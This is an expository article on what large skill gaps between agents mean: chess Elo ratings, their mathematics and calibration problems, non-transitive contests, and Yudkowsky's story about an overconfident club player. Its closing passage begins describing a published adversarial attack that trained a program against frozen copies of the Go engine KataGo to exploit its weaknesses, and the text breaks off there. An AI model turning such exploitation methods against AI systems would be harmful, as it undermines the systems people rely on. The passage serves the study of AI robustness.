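# What it means for one agent to be substantially more capable than another

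## What a skill gap is, and why some people doubt large ones

A skill gap is the difference in how well two agents achieve their goals in the same domain under the same conditions. An agent is anything that chooses actions toward a goal, whether a person, a computer program or a team. A domain is a kind of task or contest, such as chess, surgery or weather forecasting. Nobody disputes that small gaps exist, but claims of large ones are more contentious because they usually come with predictions that the weaker agent will lose, perhaps even with a head start, and that its advice is useless. People make such predictions about chess players, and now also about humans and AI systems.

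Most of the measured evidence comes from chess, where every move of a serious game is recorded and computer programs can grade the moves afterwards. Regular tournament players also have an Elo rating, which organisers calculate from results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their scores against each other.

### The chess ladder

Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, put beginners below 1000 on the Elo scale and grandmasters above 2500. Club players' ratings span much of the range between. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, a study of how far into a game players can follow known opening moves, the average rating was 1721 in Class B, 1915 in Class A and 2103 among candidate masters. FIDE (2023), the game's international governing body, awards the titles of International Master and grandmaster only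 for standard over-the-board chess. An International Master has normally reached 2400 and a grandmaster 2500, and both keep the title for life even if their play declines.

The world chess champion wins the title in a match, so the champion may not be the highest-rated player. In November 2026 the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju of India, was rated 2710 and ranked 26th in the world, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026). His challenger, Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, was rated 2782. The top-rated human, Magnus Carlsen of Norway, was a little above 2800.

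Engines, the programs that play games such as chess or Go, rank above all of them. Chess engines are superhuman, meaning better than the best humans in a stated domain. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer especially difficult.

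### Domain, goal and conditions

Practice in one domain carries over poorly to others. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) reviews earlier experiments in which chess players' trained perception did not help them remember shapes, and their planning ability did not help them with the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning. In the paper's own experiment, on 92 students, expert video-game players did no better than the others at two tests of attention. Someone who finds a gap in chess therefore needs separate evidence to infer a gap in another skill.

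The goal matters too, even within a single game like chess. According to DT Next's *World Chess Championship* (2026), after nine of the fourteen games in the 2026 world championship match, Gukesh, the champion, had drawn seven and lost two. Sindarov, the challenger, could take the title by drawing every remaining game, while Gukesh needed at least two wins to reach a tiebreak. A style that is very hard to beat but seldom wins would have suited Sindarov but not helped Gukesh.

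Performance also depends on conditions, of which time is the best studied. Vidulich and Tsang compared the same 20 grandmasters in slow games, at about three minutes a move, and in blitz games, at about seven and a half seconds a move. They had a chess program find the best move in each position and averaged how much worse the grandmasters' moves were, in units of roughly one pawn. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 in slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz. They also recount that Garry Kasparov's level of play fell from 2750 to 2646 when he faced several strong opponents at once. Other researchers calculated that a drop of that size would have taken him from first in the world to about 60th. Gukesh lost the fifth game of the 2026 match after a bad queen move. In interviews carried in ETV Bharat's *World Chess Championship* (2026), both players blamed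 the move on his shortage of time.

Time pressure doesn't necessarily shrink the gap between two players on the same clock, since both get worse. It matters more when one player has extra time, or when someone directly compares scores that two agents earned under different conditions.

### Three meanings of "far more capable"

In the plainest sense, one agent is substantially more capable than another if it almost always wins from an even start. *Relative ability*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, defines "superhuman" this way and uses computer chess in 2006 as the example. Arbital's *Superintelligent* has a lower grade, "weakly superhuman", for a machine that beats the very best humans most of the time and most humans all of the time.

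A more demanding claim is that the stronger agent wins even with a handicap, a disadvantage it accepts, such as starting a chess game without a queen. In the vocabulary of *relative ability*, "strongly superhuman" agents may win even from a much worse starting position.

The remaining meaning is that the weaker agent has no useful advice to give the stronger one. The stronger agent is then efficient relative to the weaker one, meaning that the weaker agent cannot expect to improve on the stronger one's choices, given the stronger one's goals. Efficiency is always relative to an observer, so a grandmaster's moves may be efficient relative to a beginner even though a chess engine might find many errors in them.

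These meanings are easy to confuse, but an agent can be more capable in one sense and not in another. If one sprinter always runs 100 metres in 10.0 seconds and another always takes 10.3, the faster one wins every race, but a five-metre head start reverses the result. Chess programs won for years without being efficient. According to the approximate dates in *relative ability*, computers always beat humans by 2006, but teams of a human and a program began losing to programs playing alone only around 2016. So for about a decade, people who had no hope of beating the programs could still improve the programs' moves.

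Tic-tac-toe separates the meanings in the opposite direction. With a little practice, almost anyone can learn to play it so well that no adviser can improve their moves and no opponent can beat them. Arbital gives the example of a superintelligence, a machine that is either far better than all humans or else perfect at every kind of mental task, which could still only draw against such a player. An agent might also be able to win from far behind but have a few strange weak spots, so that it occasionally plays a move that a human master can see is wrong. A perfect record from even starts is good evidence for the first meaning, but it doesn't show how big a handicap would cancel the advantage or whether the loser noticed something the winner missed.

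### Humman and the visiting master

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who argues that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone, has a fictional chess player named Mr. Humman express the doubts about large skill gaps. Humman belongs to a chess club in a small American town. He places himself in the club's "top tier" with Mr. Neumann, whom he has not played for some years and whom everyone else considers the town champion. When an International Master named Assi visits and offers everyone a game, a young woman named Tessa asks Humman what his chances are, and he says forty-sixty in Assi's favour.

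Tessa looks up the figures. Humman would need a rating of about 2330 to score 40% against a player rated 2400. The story never gives his real rating, but under the usual Elo formula, an average Class B player would expect about 2 points from 100 such games. She then offers him a bet at three-to-one odds. If he believed his own estimate, he would expect to gain 60 cents per dollar staked. He declines, saying he is a chess player, not a gambler.

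Assi beats Humman while playing two other people and editing an essay on a laptop. He even leaves many of Humman's mistakes unpunished so that the game will last long enough to teach Humman something. Humman notices none of this. He thinks he put up a good fight and lost through bad luck near the end, when Assi took his last rook. The only advantage he grants the master is speed, which he could see for himself, and he then proposes that they play as partners.

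Afterwards he and Tessa argue in the town grocery, first about chess and later about artificial intelligence. Humman applies the same theory to minds in general. He holds that any species with language and abstract thought has reached the top tier, and that even aliens with a billion-year head start would be no smarter. Two flying robots the size of mosquitoes then kill them both.

### The case for doubt

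Humman is a fool, but several of his premises are true, and a more careful person could make a respectable case out of them.

He begins from the fact that skill has many parts. One player is better at forks (attacking two pieces at once), another at building solid pawn positions, and a third knows a particular opening inside out. The evidence for this is stronger than it appears in the story. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) gave strong players who specialised in different openings positions to remember and problems to solve, some from their own openings and some not. In their own openings, the players performed about as well as people a full standard deviation above them in general skill. The tests used set positions rather than whole games, and an opponent can often steer a game away from a specialist's favourite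 lines, but the effect is large. Tessa's answer is that the many small differences between two players mostly favour the same player.

Humman also argues that the most important lessons in chess come early and can't be learned twice, so a professional who has played three times as many games has not gained three times as much, and may be only 10% better at forks. If every skill had a ceiling that a diligent amateur could get close to, large gaps between experienced players would be rare, and "tier" would fairly describe the differences that remained.

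His last point about chess is that form varies. The week before, he had lost to a player he normally beats, after a bad night's sleep. Elite results don't always follow the ratings either. Sportal.bg lists two world championship matches since 2006 that the lower-rated player won, Viswanathan Anand's in 2010 and Ding Liren's in 2023. In 2016 Carlsen was rated 81 points above Sergey Karjakin and still needed a tiebreak to keep his title. But these gaps were all under 100 points, so they show that form can matter a lot when the gap is modest, not that it would matter as much when the gap is 600 points.

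Doubts about large skill gaps have more support outside chess. The essay Keep the Future Human contains two objections to the phrase "human-level" AI: people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, and intelligence has many dimensions, so an AI could be far above humans in some and well below them in others. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. They argue that evolution fitted people for a narrow range of tasks, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. But they also say that Carlsen is no match for an engine, so one can reject a single scale of intelligence and still accept an enormous gap within one domain. Much of the argument about large gaps is about how far they extend beyond the domain where they were measured.

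Goldfeder and colleagues also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who hold that the human brain is extremely general because in principle it can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Humman has a cruder version of this argument, which neither man makes, that a mind able to simulate any process cannot meet anything smarter than itself. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The condition "given enough time" matters a great deal when comparing agents, because hardly any contest allows enough time.

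### Whether anyone thinks like Humman

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the story, and many disliked it. One who shares nearly all of Yudkowsky's views called Humman a caricature, so unlikeable that he seems like a straw man. Another wrote that nobody influential in current AI debates reasons this way, and that Yudkowsky should answer the serious disagreements instead. Others recognised the type, and one observed that plenty of people make Humman's arguments about superintelligence, though nobody seems to make them about chess. Readers also complained that the "Ethiopian" opening in which Humman specialises does not exist, and that he is surprised to see a master castle early, which is standard advice for beginners.

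Real chess players make a milder form of Humman's error. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had on average almost 19 years of tournament experience. The players put their own ability 89 Elo points above their actual ratings. A real advantage of that size would earn them about 62 points in every 100 games against opponents with the same official rating. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed. The weakest players overestimated themselves most, and the top players judged themselves accurately.

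A Class B player with Humman's opinion of himself would be off by about 600 points, nearly seven times the average error in the survey. So the mistake is common, but rarely close to that large. David Dunning, one of the psychologists behind the Dunning–Kruger effect, explains in APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* that people who lack expertise also lack the expertise they would need to notice the gap. When Tessa asks whether an International Master might have insights about chess that Humman has missed, Humman says he can't think of any.

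## How rating scales turn results into a measured gap

Nobody can see a skill gap directly, so a rating scale uses results to estimate it as a number. Arpad Elo, a physicist, developed the chess scale and set out its theory in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). Other games and sports have since adopted it, as have developers who compare AI systems.

### From results to a rating

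Take two players and call the difference between their ratings d. The player who is d points ahead has an expected score (the average points per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw one half) of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Dividing the share of points the stronger player should win, E, by the share that player should drop, 1 − E, gives the odds in the stronger player's favour: E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400). Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies these odds by ten, so a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point gap means 100 to 1. The number 400 is a convention that sets the size of a rating point. The starting level is also arbitrary, since adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

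The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Elo's formula is the same model with strength set to 10^(rating/400). A player with a 400-point lead therefore has ten times the opponent's strength and a 10 in 11 chance of winning. The basic model has no draws, so chess uses the expected score in place of the chance of winning.

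FIDE's rating regulations (2023) use a printed table instead of the formula. The table roughly follows a bell curve, which approaches 100% faster than the formula does, so the two agree at small gaps and differ at large ones.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score (formula) | Odds | FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 | 92% |
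| 800 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 | 100% |

After a game, each player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings respond. FIDE uses K = 40 for newcomers and for most players under 18, 20 for other players who have never reached 2400, and 10 for those who have. Suppose a 1500 player with K = 20 meets a 1700 player. The 1500 player's expected score is 0.24, so a win raises their rating by 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points, a draw raises it by 5.2, and a loss lowers it by 4.8. If the opponent has the same K, their rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

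A player whose rating is too low will score better than predicted and gain points until the predictions are accurate. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, show that for two players the expected change is zero at exactly one rating difference, the one that predicts their true score. The ratings never settle there permanently, because each game moves them, but they stay close.

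Reading the table in reverse also gives a performance rating, the rating that would best explain one set of results. A player who scores 76% against opponents averaging 2000 has performed at about 2200. FIDE calculates a newcomer's first rating this way, after adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents so that a few lucky or unlucky games don't produce an extreme rating.

### Two gaps worked out

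The rating of 2330 that Tessa presents to Mr. Humman in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* comes from the formula. A 40% score means odds of 0.4/0.6, or two to three. The formula converts those odds to 400 × log10(0.4/0.6), or about −70 points relative to the master's 2400. A gap this small can be checked against real results, because players 70 points apart meet often and a few hundred of their games would show whether 40% is right.

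The other example comes from *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, in which titotal, a blogger and amateur player, estimates his own FIDE rating at about 1100 and the engine Stockfish 14's at 3549. The gap is 2,449 points, and 10^(2449/400) is about 1.3 million, so by the formula he should score about one point in every 1.3 million games.

The arithmetic is the same as before, but the second number is an extrapolation, because nobody has played 1.3 million games against Stockfish. The inputs are also uncertain. titotal got the figure of 1100 by putting his ratings from the website lichess into an online calculator, and an error of 200 points in either direction would change the answer to 1 in 420,000 or 1 in 4.2 million.

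A deeper problem is that at such long odds, the rare upsets no longer depend mainly on chess skill. titotal remarks that his chance against Magnus Carlsen, which the formula puts at 1 in 24,000, would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. Against Stockfish, he thinks his most likely way to win is to stumble on a bug in the program. Suppose that illness, a crash or some other accident gives the weaker side a win once in 10,000 games. Its score then can't fall below 1 in 10,000, however badly it plays, so no head-to-head record could show a gap of more than about 1,600 points.

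What can a long run of defeats establish? If a player's true chance of scoring anything in a game is p, the chance of getting nothing from n games is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three: after n games without a point, one can be 95% confident that the true chance is below 3/n. A hundred straight losses put it below 3%, which corresponds to a gap of at least 600 points. A thousand put it below 0.3%, or about 1,000 points. To confirm titotal's 1 in 1.3 million, he would have to lose about four million games in a row. Ten straight losses, which most people would find quite convincing, only establish a gap of around 180 points. (The rule of three is a little off for so few games, so that figure uses the exact equation.)

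Demonstrating a gap head to head therefore takes ten times as many games for every extra 400 points. Rating systems avoid this by linking the two players through intermediate ones. Six steps of about 408 points lead from 1100 to 3549. At each step the stronger side scores about 91%, and a few hundred games are enough to check that. But multiplying the odds along the chain assumes that gaps in chess skill add up, and the rating formula can't be used to test this assumption because it is built into the formula.

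### How well the predictions hold up

Large databases let researchers check the formula at gaps of up to 800 or 900 points. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, has done this several times. His *The Elo rating system* (2011) used 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010, nearly every game FIDE rated in that period. The results had the shape the formula predicts, but favourites scored a little less than predicted. Players 240 points ahead scored about 76% instead of 80%, and players exactly 400 points ahead scored 88.2% over 836 games. Multiplying every rating difference by five-sixths made the predictions fit, so a 600-point lead was worth about 500 points in practice.

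In the same data, players rated 700 to 900 points above their opponents scored between 98% and 100%. So at least at the gaps Sonas could check, chess is not so chaotic that the weaker side always keeps a decent chance. There was perhaps a hint of levelling off at about 99%, but there were too few games with gaps that large to be sure.

By the early 2020s the fit was much worse. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that players 200 points ahead scored 68%, and players 500 points ahead scored about 85%, where FIDE's table has 96%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against 1400-rated opponents instead of the expected 8%. Judging by their results against common opponents, players rated 1000 and players rated 2000 differed in strength by less than 600 points.

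Sonas mostly blames how new players entered the system. From about 2015, many more newcomers started with ratings near 1000 or 1100, which were too low for how well they already played. They took points from their first opponents, who then became slightly underrated and took points from others, and the effect spread upwards through the whole list. In an earlier report, *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2023), Sonas argues that age alone doesn't explain the problem, because ratings were too spread out among players of every age. The report does find that children improve faster than their ratings and older players decline faster than theirs, with the turning point at about age 29.

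FIDE acted on Sonas's advice in March 2024 by compressing all ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000. A player rated 1000 gained 400 points, one rated 1500 gained 200, and one rated 2000 gained none. In his simulations, this removed about two-thirds of the error.

The curve has roughly the right shape, but the size of a point varies along the scale. This matters little for a gap of 70 points but a great deal for a gap of 2,449. If the true gap between titotal and Stockfish is five-sixths of the nominal one, his chance is about 1 in 126,000. If it is 60%, the ratio Sonas later found between ratings of 1000 and 2000, his chance is about 1 in 4,700. Nobody knows whether either ratio applies all the way up to engines. With either correction, he would still lose practically every game, but his chance would no longer be 1 in 1.3 million.

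### The 400-point rule

FIDE counts a rating difference of more than 400 points as exactly 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92%. A win therefore earns the favourite at least 0.08 × K points, or 0.8 points for a grandmaster, however weak the opponent. A strong player who scores 98% or 99% against club players can gain rating points from them indefinitely, a practice known as farming.

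One reader of Sonas's 2011 article suggested that the rule had pushed ratings apart by giving stronger players extra points. Sonas's later figures make that unlikely for most players. Favourites rated below 2400 who were at least 412 points ahead never averaged more than 92% in any period he examined, so on average they gained nothing from the cap. Titled players did gain from it for a time. Those rated 2400 to 2799 scored over 95% in such games in 2010 and 2011, but only 94.2% in 2016 and 2017, and 92.1% in 2022 and 2023.

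*FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* (TarjeiJS) describes three changes to the rule since the end of 2021. From January 2022 a player could benefit from it only once per tournament. FIDE lifted that limit in March 2024. On 1 October 2025 it abolished the cap for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people, and kept it for everybody else. The immediate cause was the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's results in two state championships, where he had just won all 11 of his games against opponents rated 2250 or lower and gained nine points, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025). He was playing to reach the number of games he needed to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, not to gain points. In his next such event he scored 5.5 out of 6 and lost 3.4 points, as *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports.

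Neither version of the rule matches actual results very well. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes figures from Sonas for 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents below 2000. The grandmasters scored 192 points, or 96.5%. The smallest gap in that group is just over 600 points, and the predicted score for a 600-point gap is already 96.9%. A cap at 92% is therefore too generous to the grandmasters. But the uncapped table requires a perfect score once the gap passes 735 points, so a typical result of one draw in 13 games lowers a grandmaster's rating. Sonas also dislikes the sudden change in the rule at 2650. A player who scored 12.5 out of 13 in such games would gain about five rating points if rated just under 2650 and lose about five if rated just over it. He would have preferred a cap at 500 or 600 points. The Polish grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja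 objected that a good rating system shouldn't predict that its top players will lose points whenever they meet weak ones.

FIDE (2024) adopted a different rule for rapid and blitz chess, under which a game doesn't count toward ratings if the players are 600 or more points apart and one of them is above 2600. This removes the temptation to gain points by playing much weaker opponents, but it also excludes the games that would show what results large rating gaps produce.

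### Draws at the top

Draws become more common as players improve. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) analysed 7.67 million tournament games and found that the share of draws rose from 22% when the two players' average rating was 1800 to 40% when it was 2400.

Frequent draws shrink the measured gap between strong players, because each draw pulls both scores towards 50%. Suppose one player wins three games for every one the other wins. If they never draw, the better player scores 75%, a gap of about 190 rating points. If they draw 80% of their games and split the rest three to one, the better player scores 55%, and the gap is 35 points. A player who wins one game in ten and draws the other nine also scores 55%, so the gap is again 35 points.

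The 35-point gap is exactly right as a forecast of the average score, but it doesn't show that one side never loses, which matters when judging who is better. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe it does in chess, ratings near the top must bunch together even if players still differ in how well they understand the game. Tic-tac-toe ratings would bunch together in the same way at a much lower level.

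### Human ratings and engine ratings

A rating is meaningful only relative to other players in the same pool, the group whose members are linked by games, either directly or through shared opponents. If two pools never meet, adding 500 points to every rating in one of them would fit the results equally well. Hamilton and colleagues therefore assume in their proofs that the players form a single connected network.

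Humans and engines rarely play each other, and engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines. Sonas raised this problem in 2003, according to the list of his older articles that accompanies *The Elo rating system*. The SSDF, a Swedish rating list for chess programs, was then based on 90,000 games between computers, so he used recent tournaments between programs and people to estimate how strong the programs were against humans. The best humans still took points off the best programs at that time, so each game helped him estimate the gap. Once engines win every game, another human loss only slightly raises the lower limit on the gap, by the rule of three. Raising it much further would take hundreds of games, which few grandmasters want to play.

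Today's engine ratings therefore depend on a small number of old games against humans and a long chain of games between engines. An error in the link to human ratings shifts every engine's rating by the same amount, so it can't be detected from the engine list alone. Hardware and time limits also differ between the human and engine pools, and frequent draws between engines compress the rating gaps at the top.

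FIDE's 2024 rating compression shows that a rating gap can change without any change in how well either side plays. It raised a rating of 1100 to 1460 and left an engine's rating of 3549 unchanged. Under the rating formula, that player's expected score against the engine rose overnight from 1 in 1.3 million to about 1 in 167,000.

### Cloned players

The measured gap between two agents also depends on which other agents are in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example with three agents, in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clearly A, B, C, but the gaps between them don't add up. The win rates correspond to a gap of 35 points between A and B and 14 between B and C, which sum to 49, while A's win rate against C corresponds to a gap of 382.

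One number per agent can't fit all three results, so Elo ratings are a compromise that gives most weight to the most frequent pairings. If there is one of each agent and every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings give A about a 78% chance against C. When copies of B are added, most games involve a B, and the ratings shift to fit those games at the expense of the few between A and C. Lanctot and colleagues find that with ten copies, the predicted chance falls to about 63%, although A still beats C nine times in ten. With unlimited copies it would fall to 57%, which corresponds to a gap of 49 points (35 plus 14).

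This can happen without cheating, such as when a developer enters many slightly different versions of one program in a rating pool. Hamilton and colleagues prove more generally that players' long-run ratings depend on who plays whom and how often, unless the gaps between players add up. If the gaps do add up, copies don't distort the ratings, because every pairing is consistent with the same set of ratings.

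### Rating the moves

All of these problems come from inferring skill from results. In chess, a strong engine can grade each move instead. The simplest measure of this kind is the average loss per move, which Vidulich and Tsang used to compare grandmasters' slow and blitz games. In 2011, the computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth developed a more elaborate one, which they call intrinsic ratings.

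Regan and Haworth use a chess engine to evaluate all the reasonable moves in each position from a set of games and measure how much worse each move is than the best one. They then fit a model of how likely the player is to choose each move, given those values. The model describes the player with two numbers, sensitivity and consistency. Sensitivity reflects how well the player distinguishes moves of nearly equal value, and consistency reflects how well the player avoids much worse moves. They fit the model to games by players at each known Elo level to learn which pairs of numbers correspond to which rating. They can then turn any player's moves into a rating, regardless of who won the games.

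Grading decisions with an engine gets much more information out of each game, because a loss that contributes a single result to an Elo calculation may contain thirty or forty decisions to grade. Even a player who loses every game gets a definite rating, which the rule of three cannot provide. The method also works for players who never met. Regan and Haworth used it to compare players from different decades and found little or no inflation, meaning that a given rating had stood for about the same quality of play over time.

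But intrinsic ratings depend on the Elo ratings used to calibrate them, so if the official ratings are too spread out, the intrinsic ones will be too. Regan had little reliable data below about 1500 and had to calibrate that end of the scale by hand, partly using online school tournaments held during the pandemic. The positions also vary in difficulty. Somebody playing a much weaker opponent may reach an easily won position and then choose safe, slightly inferior moves, which the engine marks down even though they don't affect the result. The engine also has to be clearly stronger than the player, or some of the "mistakes" it finds will be its own. Engines easily meet this requirement when grading any human, but not when grading the strongest engines.

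## When a single number describes skill, and when it fails

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman objects to ratings in principle, arguing that no chess player's brain contains an engine whose strength is set by a single number. Tessa agrees, but replies that a rating only requires results between players to be consistent enough for one number per player to predict them.

Tessa imagines a record of how likely Humman is to choose each legal move in every possible chess position, allowing for factors such as how well he slept. This record would describe his play completely. She then imagines the same record for Mr. Neumann and compares the two. At each position, an arrow points towards the player whose likely moves are better, and the arrow is longer when the difference is bigger. Tessa guesses that 90% of the arrows would point to Neumann. She made the figure up, but it shows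 how Humman could be better in a few kinds of position and still lose most of the games.

The arrows need weights because some positions come up often and others almost never. Tessa weights each arrow by how likely its position is to arise when these two people play each other. A rating in effect uses the same weights for every opponent, so it can mislead when an opponent knows how to steer the game towards positions where the arrows point the other way.

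### Transitive and additive contests

A contest is transitive if A usually beats C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive contest. Elo ratings make the stronger assumption that the contest is additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C.

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, additivity predicts that A has 9 to 1 odds against C and wins 90% of the time, whereas transitivity predicts only that A beats C more than half the time.

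A contest can be transitive but not additive. Suppose a coin toss decides half of all games and the better player wins the rest. Then A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, but A also beats C only 75% of the time, because that is the highest win rate possible. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings predict 68%, 68% and 82% instead. In the trio of agents that Lanctot and colleagues constructed, by contrast, A beats C far more often than additivity predicts.

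One can test for additivity by adding the log-odds around a loop, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. In an additive contest the total is always zero. Hamilton and colleagues build on a general version of this idea, in which any table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into an additive part and a leftover part made of loops. The leftover can be large even when the contest is transitive, as in the coin-toss game.

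The difference matters most for very large gaps, which people usually estimate by adding up smaller ones. If chess were transitive but not additive, the chain of players between titotal and Stockfish would still show that Stockfish is the favourite, but not that the odds are 1.3 million to one.

### A transitive contest that Elo ranks wrongly

When additivity fails, Elo can even put players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give an example with three players. Player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 crushes player 3. The correct order is 1, 2, 3, but Elo can rate player 2 highest.

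To see why, suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time, and every pair plays equally often. Over one game against each opponent, player 1 averages 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 points, player 2 averages 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, and player 3 averages 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. With a balanced schedule like this, the best-fitting Elo ratings always follow the order of total points. Player 2 is therefore rated about 77 points above player 1, which predicts that player 2 will win 61% of the games between them, although player 2 actually wins 45%.

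Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the ratings are for. Player 2 would be the favourite in a tournament where everyone plays everyone, because reliably beating weak opponents earns a lot of points. But someone who used the ratings to bet on a match between players 1 and 2 would back the wrong player.

### Strength and consistency

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers instead of one. When the contest is transitive, these have a simple interpretation as strength, s, and consistency, v. The chance that player i beats player j is then

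P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_i × v_j × (s_i − s_j)))

The stronger player is always the favourite, and by how much depends on how consistent both players are. A very consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and nearly always loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's results are closer to even against everybody. If every consistency equals 1, the formula is the same as Elo's except for the size of a rating point.

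The three players above fit this model exactly. One solution gives player 1 a strength of 1 and a consistency of 0.117, player 2 a strength of 0.5 and a consistency of 3.43, and player 3 a strength of 0 and a consistency of 1.72. Player 1 is the strongest but so erratic that the advantage hardly shows. (Six numbers can easily fit three results, so the exact fit is no evidence for the model. It only shows that the model can represent a case that Elo can't.)

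The general version, which Bertrand and colleagues call a disc game, also covers cycles. Each player's two numbers are a point on a plane, and the win probabilities depend on where the points lie relative to the centre. They prove that all the players belong to one cycle if their points surround the centre, and that the contest is fully transitive if the points lie to one side of it. They also prove that a method called disc decomposition can split any table of log-odds into a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. They call the whole contest transitive if the largest of these disc games is the transitive one.

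The researchers tried it on 4.7 million Lichess chess games, in which players rated above 2400 met players rated above 2200, and on 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Most pairs of players never meet or meet only a few times, which makes their win rates very noisy, so they kept only pairs with many games. Among chess players who had met more than 80 times, the main piece was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

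The chess result is good evidence that cycles don't matter much among strong online players. But it covers a narrow range of skill, and people who play each other 80 times aren't a random sample. Lanctot and colleagues cite other work that found violations of transitivity in human chess records and among Go programs.

The evidence that real games aren't additive comes from prediction. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the entries in tables of results between game-playing programs and tried to predict them. Averaged over all the games, the disc decomposition predicted the hidden results better than Elo. The improvement was largest for games that experts regard as cyclic, such as Blotto, in which players divide their troops between several battlefields. Using extra numbers to describe each player didn't help for Connect Four, and the researchers say they don't know why.

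### Where cycles are common

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill and rare at both ends. This would explain why they rarely show up between strong chess players even though they exist in most games. If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level, the resulting shape is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow at the top, like a spinning top.

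There are many ways to be mediocre. Two mediocre players may have opposite strengths, and one's style may happen to counter the other's. There are far fewer ways to play almost perfectly, so results at the top depend mostly on skill. There are also few ways to play badly enough to lose to everyone, including people who are trying to lose.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be very wide. Suppose two Go players each begin by filling their own half of the board, placing the stones in an order that encodes an identification number. Once each has read the other's number, they consult a prearranged list of who should beat whom, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The list is arbitrary, so it can contain a cycle that includes every available number. A full-size Go board allows enough different orders for a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, and even tic-tac-toe allows enough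 for a cycle of 47.

The proof shows that enormous cycles exist, but only among strategies that hardly try to win, and nobody plays that way. To find out where cycles occur in more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues collected roughly 1,000 programs for each of several games. They varied how far the programs looked ahead, gave them different random seeds, and included some that tried to lose. They then sorted the programs into layers. The top layer is, at least approximately, the smallest mix of strategies that no other strategy can beat on average. They removed that layer and found the next one in the same way. A layer with many members means that no single style is enough at that level.

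In the nine real games studied, including Go on a tiny board, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II, the layers were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends. (The StarCraft II strategies came from a program's training, not from the sampling method.) Several games that theorists invented for study didn't have this shape. In Blotto, the layers kept growing all the way to the top because an expert has to choose unpredictably among more and more plans.

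This is encouraging for rating very strong agents with one number. But outside StarCraft II, the programs in these samples were general-purpose players, strong or weak, and none had trained to beat a particular opponent.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs for that purpose. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine, which plays far better than any human. Like most modern Go engines, it combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead.

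Engines like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The new program, called the adversary, instead played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

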